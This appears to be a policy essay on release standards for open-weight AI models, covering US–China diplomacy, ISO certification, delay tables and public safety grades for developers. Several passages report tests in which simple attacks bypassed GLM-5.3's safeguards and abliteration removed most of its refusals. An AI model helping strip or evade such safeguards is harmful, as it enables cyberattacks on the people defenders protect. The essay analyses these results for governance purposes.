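Few people openly call for a ban on open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights* found nobody in August who admitted to leading that side, and it describes most AI safety organisations as quietly neutral. It counted well over a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, that had signed the July letter in favour of open weights.

The letter's signatories ask governments not to prohibit open weights, and a release standard that blocked a few models a year would not be such a ban. Some signatories seem to accept this distinction. OpenAI signed, and in August its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. Others may fear that a narrow limit would soon widen. That fear has some basis, because a fixed ceiling on hacking ability would block more of the best models each year as they improve.

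Anthropic says it supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) set out the company's complaint about Z.ai in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They concede that the model can help defenders. Anthropic sells a competing closed product, which is a reason to repeat its tests. On the central point, though, CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

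The White House is relying on America's lead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Unlike a voluntary standard, chip controls don't need a Chinese developer's consent. But they slow its harmless models as well as its dangerous ones, and they give it no reason to test either. The administration has also excluded open-weight models from its own review, at least at first.

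Others object to any limit that one country adopts alone. They argue that if American companies hold back, users will download Chinese models, and the United States will lose influence without becoming safer. Chinese models already have more downloads on Hugging Face than American ones. The American government has added to the problem. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that in June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, and that the company switched both off for everyone for 18 days because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. A hospital in Brazil could reasonably conclude that it is safer to depend on weights it has already downloaded, whoever made them.

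### What partial adoption achieves

A standard that only some developers adopt delays the first dangerous release until a developer that ignores the standard can publish one. The length of the delay is easy to calculate if one knows when each developer could publish. Suppose company A could publish a model with some dangerous ability in May, B in July and C in October. If only C ignores the standard, the delay is five months.

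| Who follows the standard | First dangerous download | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | May | None |
| B and C | May | None |
| A | July | 2 months |
| A and B | October | 5 months |

A standard can gain defenders two months with one adopter and no time with two, depending on which developers adopt it. In the late summer of 2026, Z.ai was in company A's position on hacking. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash both scored 0% on a test where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos. If Z.ai alone had followed a strict standard, this ability would probably have taken longer to appear in a downloadable model. If only Moonshot and DeepSeek had followed it, defenders would have gained no time. Promoters of a standard should therefore put most of their effort into the two or three leading open-weight developers, even if a long list of signatories looks more impressive.

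Defenders can do a lot with a few months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected defenders, who by Anthropic's count found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 around the end of August. Finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it, but without the delay, many of those flaws would presumably still have been there when attackers first got a similar model. A delay this short would help much less against pathogens.

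Pressure from hosts works better for models that are too large for most people to run on their own computers. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so most people who want to run it have to rent computers from a company that could refuse to host it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, or about 160 gigabytes at the same compression, which fits on a single well-equipped server. Its lighter version, GLM-5.3-Flash, is even easier to run, and in Anthropic's tests it built attacks from known flaws for about $20 each.

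Large buyers have more influence over what developers do next. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that security work falls to whoever runs a downloaded model, and a certificate would save buyers some of that work. If banks and ministries outside China began to ask for certificates, Z.ai would have a commercial reason to get certified even if no Chinese law required it. This incentive would be weaker for a company that makes its money in its home market.

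Rivals can also use the same tests without sharing a law. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*, tested American and Chinese models side by side. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine developers with public tests, arranged under the four risks in the European Code of Practice:

| Developer | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ |
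| OpenAI | B |
| xAI, Z.ai | C+ |
| Google, Alibaba | C |
| Meta | D+ |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Mistral | F+ |

The grades don't divide by country. Z.ai does as well as xAI and better than Google, and the lowest grade goes to a French company that signed the Code. The grades don't settle whether a model should be released, because tests of this kind mostly measure how a model answers harmful requests, and its refusals can be removed. Anthropic used abliteration to cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate to 6%. But developers don't pay to be graded publicly, and their governments don't have to give permission. A similar table that scored models after their refusals were removed would be far more useful for judging releases.

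Compliant developers could still lose ground quickly. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out within about eleven weeks, so a company that held a model back for three months of testing that summer would have launched it after all three. It could have sold hosted access while it waited, but that doesn't help a company whose customers want the weights. The loss would be smallest if the standard required slow tests only for models near a ceiling and the assessors worked fast. Letting a compliant company publish whatever its least careful rival has published would remove the loss, but the permitted danger would then rise with every such release.

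### The diplomatic openings

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the EU called for control of advanced AI. They want mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access, and common standards. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify them, and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds. The signatories, listed in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, do not include China, the United States, or France, where Mistral is based, although the EU did sign. Other countries can still join, but the governments with the most influence over open-weight developers have so far not signed.

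Five days later Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards. It cited the International Telecommunication Union as a model for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for verification, and suggested starting with comparable test methods and incident reports. The UN General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. These meetings could produce a mandate for common tests. A binding convention looks distant, since President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

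The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The most relevant promise for open weights from either government came on 10 November, when, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release.

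Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The main result Bessent reported was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Trump said the two leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They are expected to meet again in Miami in December. As a modest next step, both governments could test the same public model, such as GLM-5.3, and compare their scores. They would learn whether their tests give similar results, without either having to reveal a secret model.

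### What ISO could do without a shared regulator

ISO can bring Chinese and American experts into the same committee even though their governments share no regulator and have little trust in each other. Neither country has to accept the other's law or laboratories to vote on a text. ISO can't make Z.ai delay a release, but it could settle questions that otherwise keep test results from being used across borders: what counts as removing refusals, how much effort evaluators must put into an attack, how they report scores, and how laboratories prove their competence.

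Biometric Update notes that even a UN convention would not settle whether one country would recognise an evaluation done in another. ISO's ordinary methods are best suited to that problem. A Chinese developer is unlikely to send unreleased weights to a laboratory in California, or an American developer to one in Beijing. Under a common standard, each could use an accredited laboratory at home and publish a certificate in the same form.

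Open weights make such a certificate unusually easy to check. After release, a laboratory in any country can download the exact file and repeat the test, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 without needing Z.ai's permission. Exposing a false certificate would damage the developer and the laboratory it used, and buyers abroad could refuse their next certificate. The check comes too late to prevent that model's release, so this approach would work much better for dangers people can recover from than for help with a pandemic virus.

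Governments would still have to agree on limits for the most dangerous capabilities. If the United States and China agreed on even one, such as a limit on how much a model can help someone make known pathogens, each could enforce it on its own companies under its own law, and ISO could supply a common method for measuring it. Neither country would lose much business, because hardly any paying customer needs a model that can teach a novice to make smallpox.
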